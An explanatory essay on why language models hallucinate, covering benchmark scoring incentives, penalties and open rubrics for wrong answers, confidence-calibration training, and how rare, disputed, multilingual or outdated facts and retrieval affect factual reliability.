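Scores can affect a model's behaviour directly. Developers often use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Wang and colleagues explain that the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under this scheme, declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer. Scores also affect behaviour indirectly, because developers compare versions of a model by their test scores when choosing data and training methods. Kalai and colleagues make a good case that this kind of scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty,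 but they don't measure how much hallucination it causes. Developers can also resist this incentive, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

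GPT-5-mini also tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. When the researchers told it to make its best guess every time, it answered nearly all the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% o4-mini got under the same instruction. Its low score had therefore come from declining to guess, not from knowing less than o4-mini. The extra answers made up about 62% of the questions but added less than 6 points of accuracy, so only about 9% of them were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without being told to guess.

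### Putting a price on errors

The obvious repair is to take points off for mistakes, as some school exams do. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost L points. The expected score from answering is then:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays only if this is above zero. Rearranging p − L + pL > 0 gives p(1 + L) > L, and so:

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% it should abstain, since answering would score an expected 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At 75% the two choices are equal. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. An ordinary test has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

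A small penalty for wrong answers would have reversed the ranking of the two OpenAI models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, then per 100 questions GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L. The scores are equal at L = 4.6 / 56.0, or about 0.08, so GPT-5-mini comes out ahead if a wrong answer loses more than about a twelfth of a point.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small slip in a study aid. A single penalty can't fit all of these cases, and a model can't adjust its answers to a penalty that isn't stated. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric.

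### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then added a rule that offered 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining. These four rules correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. For example, 75% credit for abstaining leads to the same choices as a penalty of 3, since in both cases answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

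They also wanted to know whether each way of scoring would favour a model that hallucinates less. For this they used a simple consistency check. The model answers twice, then reads both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the first answer stands, and otherwise the model abstains. (With the rule that gives no credit for abstaining, the model picks the better of the two answers instead.)

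The shares below are for questions asked without a rule. They come from subtracting the study's rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
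| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third of them for Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who wanted to rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the version with the check scored higher for every model at every penalty, including zero.

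Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, the average scores per question were:

| | No rule stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on all 4,326 questions. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that a model gave more than one wrong answer for every three right ones, so fewer than 75% of its answers were correct. The models had just been given a rule under which they should answer only when their chance of being right was above 75%. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than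 90% of the answers were correct.

A user can apply this method by adding to a question that a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three, and the model should decline when it isn't confident enough to answer. This evidence suggests that the model will then give fewer false answers, but that on questions this hard, fewer than 75% of the answers it does give will be right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely write such rules into real questions, so a test without them is closer to everyday use. Their scoring also recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, not hedged answers such as "I would guess". The experiment shows which version of a model a stated rule would favour, but not how much effect training with such rules would have, because it included no such training.

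### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach leaves the model free to answer but rewards it for an accurate statement of how sure it is. Damani and others (2026) developed a well-known version of this, which Wang and colleagues describe. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reward is:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, and the squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

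If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²]. The part in brackets is smallest when c equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. At p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, and stating 95% gives about 0.24. Under the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, both would give 0.6, so overstating confidence wouldn't lower the reward. The model still earns more for better answers, because the highest expected reward at each p is p², which rises with p.

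Wang and colleagues found that this incentive, though right in theory, only partly worked when they used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model's percentages came closer to its success rate on average, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's behavior before training. They drew ten responses to each question from Qwen3-8B and two other small models before the training. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers had high values too. Reinforcement learning of this kind learns only from responses the model produces. If a model states 95% in 999 answers out of 1,000 and 30% in one, training rarely has a chance to reward it for stating 30% on a hard question. Wang and colleagues prove a general form of this for a simplified model of the process,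 in which training raises or lowers the use of each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it. The model then shifts its answers among a few high values until its average confidence matches its accuracy.

To fix this, they train the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. For each question they draw 50 responses from the model and give each one a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.4, so the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, which keeps the average target at 0.4. They then pick equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model sees low confidence as often as high, and train it to copy the reasoning only from correct responses.

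With this preparation, five methods of confidence training gave better calibration and discrimination over 16 sets of test questions, at about the same accuracy. The researchers were testing their own method, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, so the result still needs to be confirmed by others and on larger models. Still, their diagnosis explains why earlier attempts corrected average confidence but did little else.

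### Teaching a small model to report its own consistency

An independent experiment had the same shortage of low-confidence examples. A model is more often right when it gives the same answer every time than when its answers vary, so its consistency could be used to teach it how confident to be. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set a target confidence based on how many answers were correct, from 5% if none were to 95% if all ten were. He then trained the model to give its most common answer and that percentage.

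Cacioli had registered his plan in advance, including a rule for when to stop. The plan used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that training wouldn't teach the model falsehoods. But the plan failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which is about chance level, and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%.

The filter caused this problem by removing 893 of the 2,000 questions, mostly those with a target of 5%. Nearly all the remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could fit its training data by always stating 95%.

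Cacioli then retrained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same percentages in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from matching each percentage to the right question. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the filter, which suggests that the wrong answers in the training set didn't cause the loss.

The second attempt was not part of the registered plan, and Cacioli treats it as exploratory. The model also learned to state only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. These numbers are poorly calibrated, but a reader could still learn something useful by treating them as "doubtful" and "probably fine". On exam questions of a kind not used in training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, so much of the skill may not carry over to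 other subjects.

### What developers ask for and what they publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how they want their models to express doubt. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, lists calibration as part of honesty. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where it matters and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It also treats giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

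In the October 2025 version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence and to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. OpenAI also prefers that models express uncertainty rather than give confident information that may be wrong, as Kalai and colleagues noted in their 2025 summary. In their later paper, they object that the document only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers fits this ranking, and so does any confidence threshold for answering between 0% and 100%. A model could therefore follow the ranking and still answer at 5% confidence or abstain at 95%.

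The two companies' aims are broadly alike, but their models behaved differently on SimpleQA in February 2026. With no scoring rule, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 33% of the questions and GPT-5 on 7%. Claude's behaviour looks closer to the aims in both documents, but it was still wrong on 30% of all questions, or 45% of those it answered. GPT-5 was wrong on 47% of those it answered. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and did not design the experiment to compare companies. All of these models have since had successors.

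OpenAI's own figures show a clearer change between generations. In the system card for GPT-5, the technical report released with the model, a small reasoning version of GPT-5 abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions and was wrong on 26%, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and was wrong on 75%. Training can evidently make a model guess much less often.

More recent system cards are harder to compare with the stated aims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes its section on hallucinations to performance in cases flagged by users, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, has a part under the same heading. Such cases are a sensible test of known weak spots, but an error rate on them wouldn't show how often the model is wrong on ordinary questions or how often it abstains when it should. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a score that subtracts a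 point for each wrong answer, which rewards abstaining when the chance of being right is below 50%.

Progress has also been uneven. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI found a rise in overconfident answers when it tested that model, released in April 2026, on realistic conversations. OpenAI thought false alarms in the test might explain the rise.

OpenAI updated the free version of ChatGPT again on 29 October 2026, changing GPT-6 Luna to give shorter answers with less flattery. Infobae reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower rates than the August model. OpenAI showed these results in a chart but did not give the figures in the text. Answers to OpenAI's health questions became about 12% shorter on average, and their length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. A user would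 have been wrong to take the drier tone as a sign of greater care.

### The cost of too much hedging

Anthropic and OpenAI both reject training models to doubt everything, even though confident errors do harm. In its document, Anthropic warns against "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe choice. In its own document, OpenAI asks for plain answers without excessive qualifications where there is no valid opposing view.

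The SimpleQA experiment gives a rough estimate of when the consistency check is worth using. With no rule stated, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions for GPT-5, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 7/30, or about a quarter, as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini, which had fewer errors to remove, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which raises the threshold to about half. That seems a low bar for most factual questions, but it may not be for someone who wants ideas and can check each one in seconds.

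When the researchers told Claude to answer every question instead of sometimes abstaining, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Assuming it then answered nearly everything, a little over a quarter of the answers it had been withholding were right. The extra answers might be useful leads for a historian who can check them in an archive, but a patient asking about a dose would be better off without them.

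A hedged answer should be more useful than a refusal because the reader still gets the answer. But Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, in which case withholding a doubtful answer may be better. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that readers may interpret words such as "possibly" differently, and that it is unclear how a program that receives the answer should handle them.

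They propose a less specific answer instead. For example, when asked for the largest city in the United States, a model might lean towards Los Angeles, which is wrong. Their method would have it answer "a coastal city", which covers the likely alternatives and is also true of New York, rather than "Possibly Los Angeles", "60% Los Angeles" or "I don't know". To produce such answers, they sample many replies, group them by meaning and combine the groups into larger and larger sets, starting from the most common answer. A language model writes a claim that covers each set, and a statistical test on questions with known answers determines how broad the claims must be to reach a chosen rate of accuracy.

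With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model was more factual than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions. However, the comparison favours vague answers, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a measure of factuality that doesn't penalise them. "A coastal city" counts as correct, though it would be little use to someone who wanted the city's name. But if the question is when something happened, "in the late 2010s" may be all the reader needs.

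## How training coverage affects reliability

A model's training text may state thousands of times that Dante was born in Florence but mention a local councillor's birthplace only once. Penalties for wrong answers can change how often a model guesses, but whether a guess is right depends largely on training coverage, meaning how often, consistently and accurately the training text gives the information the answer needs.

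Repetition helps because each time "Florence" follows words about Dante's birth, pretraining slightly raises the probability of "Florence" in similar contexts. A single mention produces one small adjustment, which later training on unrelated text can undo. A fact mentioned many times also appears in many wordings, which connects it to more of the ways someone might ask for it.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

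Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this effect in models whose training text was public. They used software to find mentions of people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. For each trivia question, they then counted the documents that mention both the main subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these would be documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Such documents don't always say where he was born, so the researchers read a sample of 300 documents to see how many were useful. A third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

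Accuracy rose steeply with the number of training documents that mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

People who answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that questions about rare things are not inherently harder. To test causation directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, picked 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally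 had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model was slightly worse in general, but that alone is unlikely to explain a loss concentrated on the best-documented questions.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, tested GPT-4 and 15 other models on about 18,000 questions. They ranked entities by popularity, measured by votes, views or the number of recorded facts, and split them into three groups that each held a third of the total popularity. The "head" is a few famous entities, and the "tail" is nearly everything else, including more than 99.9% of films. The models were told to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. The last column below is derived from the published figures for GPT-4.

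| Popularity of the entity | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 63% |
| Middle | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 63% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |

GPT-4's share of correct answers was less than half as high for questions about obscure (tail) entities as for those about popular (head) ones, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted was only nine percentage points lower. When a model can decline to answer, some gaps in its training coverage lead to unanswered questions instead of the errors they would cause if it always answered.

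### Rare facts in recent models

Those models are now outdated, and so is one forecast based on them. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions and calculated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, over five million times as many as BLOOM had. Developers have since improved models in many ways besides size.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked whether recent models lack rare facts or store them but fail to recall them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, checking each fact for both storage and knowledge. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the word before the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question about it. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two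 reversed. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reversed one asks which band played its first gig there. They drew eight responses to each question and required a majority of the gradable ones to be right.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without writing out any reasoning first. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions.

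Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, and as known only if it passed all four. The surrounding passage, about 100 words long, may also have helped the model infer an answer. The difference between popular and rare facts is better evidence, because the same tests were used for both groups.

Even the "rare" facts here all came from Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training. A fact found only in one obituary or the minutes of a town meeting has far less support in the training data. GPT-5 got only 49% of the SimpleQA questions right in the experiment described earlier, so storing nearly all of one set of facts doesn't mean the model has stored nearly all facts.

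Training a model on the facts it lacks helps, but rare facts remain harder for it than common ones. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, trained four older models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a public database, with extra training on the facts that were hardest for the models. The best one, LLaMA-2-13b, scored about 82 out of 100 for reproducing the facts. All four did better on facts about things that appear often in the database than on facts about things that appear once or twice. The models had previously been trained on ordinary web text, which probably included many of the popular facts.

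### From writing valid text to recognising it

These experiments show that models make more errors where training coverage is thin. The lower bound on those errors from Kalai and colleagues, mentioned earlier, applies to calibrated models that have only been pretrained.

The proof begins with a set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones and errors. For one person's birthday in a fixed format, the correct date and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 dates are errors. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors.

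They then define a second task, which is to look at a text and judge whether it is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn as they occur in the training source, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a judge. It computes the probability of the text and accepts the text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the two tasks:

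error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can go wrong.

The judge may accept an error, but only if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|. That is at least twice the error's share of the test, which is 1/(2|E|) because the |E| errors make up half of the test in equal shares.

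The model may also reject valid text. Suppose 10% of real text falls below the threshold. This adds five percentage points to the judging error, since real text is half of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of what it writes also falls below the threshold. Very little of that can be valid, because each of the |V| valid texts has a probability of at most 1/|E| there, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 10% must be errors, which is again twice the contribution to the judging error.

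|V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For birthdays it is 2/364, or about 0.5%. δ is the difference between the share of the model's own text that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities of text above the threshold up or down.

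### What facts that appear once reveal

If the training text never gives a person's birthday and no rule predicts it, the model would be the same whatever the date was. For the proof, the date is therefore equivalent to one drawn at random after training. On average, any method of judging whether a date is that person's birthday then does no better than chance, which means an error rate of at least one half. Doubling one half, as the proof does, gives one, so a calibrated model that writes a date for such a person will nearly always be wrong.

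To estimate how many questions concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data, Kalai and colleagues adapt a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose someone collects ten statements of birthdays, five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two local people. Two of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the chance that the next statement will be about someone new is roughly 20%. Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but the method is the same for millions. The method uses the share of statements rather than the share of people, which would be half in this sample.

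For facts like birthdays, with N statements in the training text, the bound becomes:

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for chance in the sample, and the result holds with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues give the example of training text in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and conclude that a pretrained model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure assumes a very large sample. If δ is zero, the bound is 18% for 100 million statements (20% − 0.5% − 1.5%) and above 19% for ten billion. For a million statements it is only about 8%, because the allowance for chance is nearly 12 percentage points.

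The bound applies even to a model that remembers every fact it has seen once. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner that memorises every birthday in its training text. For everyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million statements, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can do. All of its mistakes are about people whose birthdays it never saw, and the proof uses the birthdays mentioned once only to estimate how many such people there are. Real models also often fail to learn or recall facts they did see, as Kandpal and colleagues measured.

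### Why the bound doesn't fix an assistant's error rate

The result assumes, for simplicity, that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one correct answer in one fixed form, and that one person's birthday gives no information about another's. It also assumes that the questions come from the same source as the training text and cover the same people in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the text contains falsehoods, states facts in several ways or doesn't match the questions people ask. They cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the link between hallucination, facts seen only once in training, and calibration.

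An assistant can avoid the bound by giving up calibration as a next-word predictor, though its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays it never mentions. An assistant that has memorised the other 80% and says "I don't know" to the rest makes no errors. Everything it writes lies above the threshold, but only 80% of real text does, because the real text gives dates where the assistant declines. So δ is 0.20, which cancels the 20% in the bound.

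The bound gives only a minimum error rate, so a model can still make many errors even when few facts appear just once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of books and articles. Their titles usually appear several times, on publishers' sites, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store such titles than an ordinary database.

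### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Training text can also cover a subject thoroughly but inaccurately. For example, if 900 pages said the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and 100 denied it, in otherwise similar sentences, a calibrated next-word predictor would give the false version a probability of 90%. More text of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. Readers have probably heard the claim before too, so the confident false answer will also sound familiar.

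A model is less likely to repeat a famous myth than the myth's frequency in training data would suggest, because many pages that mention the myth also call it one, and developers can correct it in post-training. Errors that people copy from one another without anyone writing a correction are probably harder for a model to avoid.

A model can also give a well-documented fact in place of a rare one that resembles it. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The correct answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. Someone who knows only the famous book would think the question is easy.

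### Sources that disagree

Reliable sources can contradict each other too. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which web pages give different answers. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The researchers found support for both answers to every question in authoritative public sources, and people then reviewed the material. The researchers tested 32 models without giving them access to any documents.

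Kimi K3, a large open model, gave the most complete responses, with both answers on 52.4% of the questions. It gave just one of the two on 45.3%, and on 2.4% it gave neither or added a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did nearly as well. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave both answers only 5.5% of the time on average. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each answer and found that models favoured the one with more documents. Responses also tended to be more complete when the less common answer had more documents.

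A model that gives one of two documented dates, such as for Mother Teresa's birth, isn't hallucinating, but only one date can be right and the benchmark doesn't establish which. A reader who gets a single date can't tell that the sources disagree. Pan and colleagues describe the facts as rare because the questions came from pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. But some of the people are famous, so it isn't surprising that the best models could nearly always give at least one version.

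### The language of the question

Training text can cover a fact well in one language and hardly at all in another. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, a small open model whose mostly English training text is public, on the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points during pretraining. In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy after an eighth of the training they examined and improved little afterwards. Its accuracy in most other languages stayed far lower. It stopped improving very early in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but continued to improve in French, Spanish and Catalan, which share the Latin alphabet with English.

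Across all the languages, the chance of correct recall rose with the number of documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The correlation with the logarithm of that number was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The trend is strong, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the model will get a particular fact right. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English, the best rule was to predict success if at least 108 documents mentioned both, and it was correct for 82% of the facts. Since the model got about 80% right, predicting success every time would have done almost as well. Nearly all of the rule's mistakes, more than 200, were facts that met the threshold but the model got wrong.

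In Catalan, most of the mistakes were in the opposite direction. The best threshold was 2,506 documents, but the model recalled 384 facts that fell below it, about a third of the set. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these successes to English, where the same facts were common. This transfer was limited and worked mainly for facts about names, which are often spelled the same in both languages. Larger current models may transfer more, but good answers in English are weak evidence that a model will answer the same questions well in Arabic.

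### Facts that change after training

Pretraining stops at a date called the training cutoff, and the model learns nothing from text written later unless someone supplies it. A fact can therefore be well covered in the training text but out of date. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive of ten years a month after the cutoff. Her name appears many times in the training text and her successor's never appears, so the model is likely to give her name when asked who runs the company.

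A change shortly before the cutoff can cause the same error. If the company replaced her two months before the cutoff, the training text would contain ten years of pages naming her and only two months of pages naming her successor. The model may still be more likely to give the old answer, even though the new one was also in the training text.

The main tests of factual knowledge provide little evidence about how reliably models answer questions on changing or recent facts, because their designers mostly excluded such facts. Sun and colleagues left out attributes that change, such as a rocket's latest launch, and removed recent films, books and articles. Calderon and colleagues accepted only facts that don't depend on time. Their finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store a high proportion of the tested facts therefore applies to facts such as birthplaces and first concerts, not to office-holders,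 prices or laws.

### Searching instead of remembering

Many chatbots can now look things up through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The answer then depends less on the model's training text, but the collection must contain the answer and the search must find it.

When Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo family of open models a Wikipedia passage known to contain the answer, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did. Giving the models three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also improved their results over using no search, regardless of how common the fact was, with the largest gains on rare facts.

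But the search can also have trouble with rare names. Keyword search looks for the words of the question. Newer programs convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then look for close matches. They also learn to do this from training text. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such programs on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on entities of varying popularity. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the first ten passages.

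| Search method | Rare entities | Less common entities | Common entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| NV-Embed (meaning) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (meaning, extra training on rare entities) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

On the PopQA questions, NV-Embed found the answer for nine in ten common entities but little more than half of the rare ones. Keyword search did better than NV-Embed on rare entities. RPDR, the researchers' own method, did best on them after extra training on artificial questions about rare entities. Those questions came from the same database as PopQA, though not from the same facts, and this may have inflated RPDR's score. Its advantage over the other methods was smaller on another set of questions.

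Accuracy with retrieval depends on what happens when the search succeeds and when it fails:

P(correct) = P(found) × P(correct | found) + P(not found) × P(correct | not found)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when the passages contain the answer and 20% of the time otherwise (both rates are invented). With NV-Embed's figures, it would get 83% of questions right for common entities and 58.5% for rare ones. With RPDR's figures, it would get 77% and 72%. The gap between common and rare facts in this example comes entirely from the search, and a fluent answer doesn't show whether the search found anything useful.

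Letting a model search helps with questions about events after its training cutoff, since the documents it finds can be newer than its training data. Search helps less with popular misconceptions and disputed dates, because the pages it returns may repeat the misconception or give only one side of the dispute, so someone still has to check the sources.

### Estimating coverage from outside

The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their training text, so outsiders have to estimate coverage, for example by counting documents in a public collection. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their document counts in five collections, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large sample of English web text is therefore likely to be rare in another. The match with a current model's training text is less certain,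 because developers filter out some pages and may repeat sources they value.

Popularity is easier to measure than coverage, and Calderon and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used Wikipedia page views. But page views measure interest in a subject, not how many documents state a particular fact about it. Kandpal and colleagues tested similar shortcuts, counting only the documents that mention the question's subject or only those that mention the answer. Across all questions, accuracy rose with both counts. But among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned the subject and answer together, neither count was related to accuracy.

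Even a rough ranking of topics by popularity can fail to predict which ones a model answers more accurately. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 22.8% of questions about the most popular books and 24.3% of those about moderately popular ones. Its accuracy was clearly lower only for the least popular books, at 16.9%.

Readers can roughly estimate how far to trust an answer by considering how many separate documents are likely to state that exact fact in the language of the question, and whether those documents would agree. An answer about Einstein's birthday is probably more reliable than one about the name of his landlord in Bern because far more documents state the birthday, even though both questions lead to the same popular Wikipedia page.

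## How the demands of a task affect reliability

A model that gives the right birthday for each of twenty famous physicists may still answer wrongly when a user asks which of them was born closest to midsummer. Its training text contains every fact needed to answer, but the model also has to recall all twenty dates, work out how far each is from midsummer and compare the results without making a mistake.

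*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these other demands matter by comparing the results of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four tests. The designers of all four present them as tests of reasoning.

| Test | Questions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems in arithmetic | 90.5% |
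| OlymMATH Easy | easier competition mathematics | 61.8% |
| GPQA | advanced science | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | harder competition mathematics | 13.3% |

The two OlymMATH sets require similar knowledge, but the model scored 48.5 percentage points lower on the hard set, which requires more reasoning. It also scored slightly lower on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, even though GPQA requires less reasoning, because many GPQA questions need specialist knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A model can therefore do poorly on two tests of "reasoning" for different reasons.

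Sometimes the question contains the facts needed to answer it. In MedCalcBench, for example, models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. Zhou and colleagues found that this benchmark mostly tests whether a model can find the right details in a long text. A model could use the right formula and do the arithmetic correctly but still use last year's blood pressure.

### How ADeLe describes questions and models

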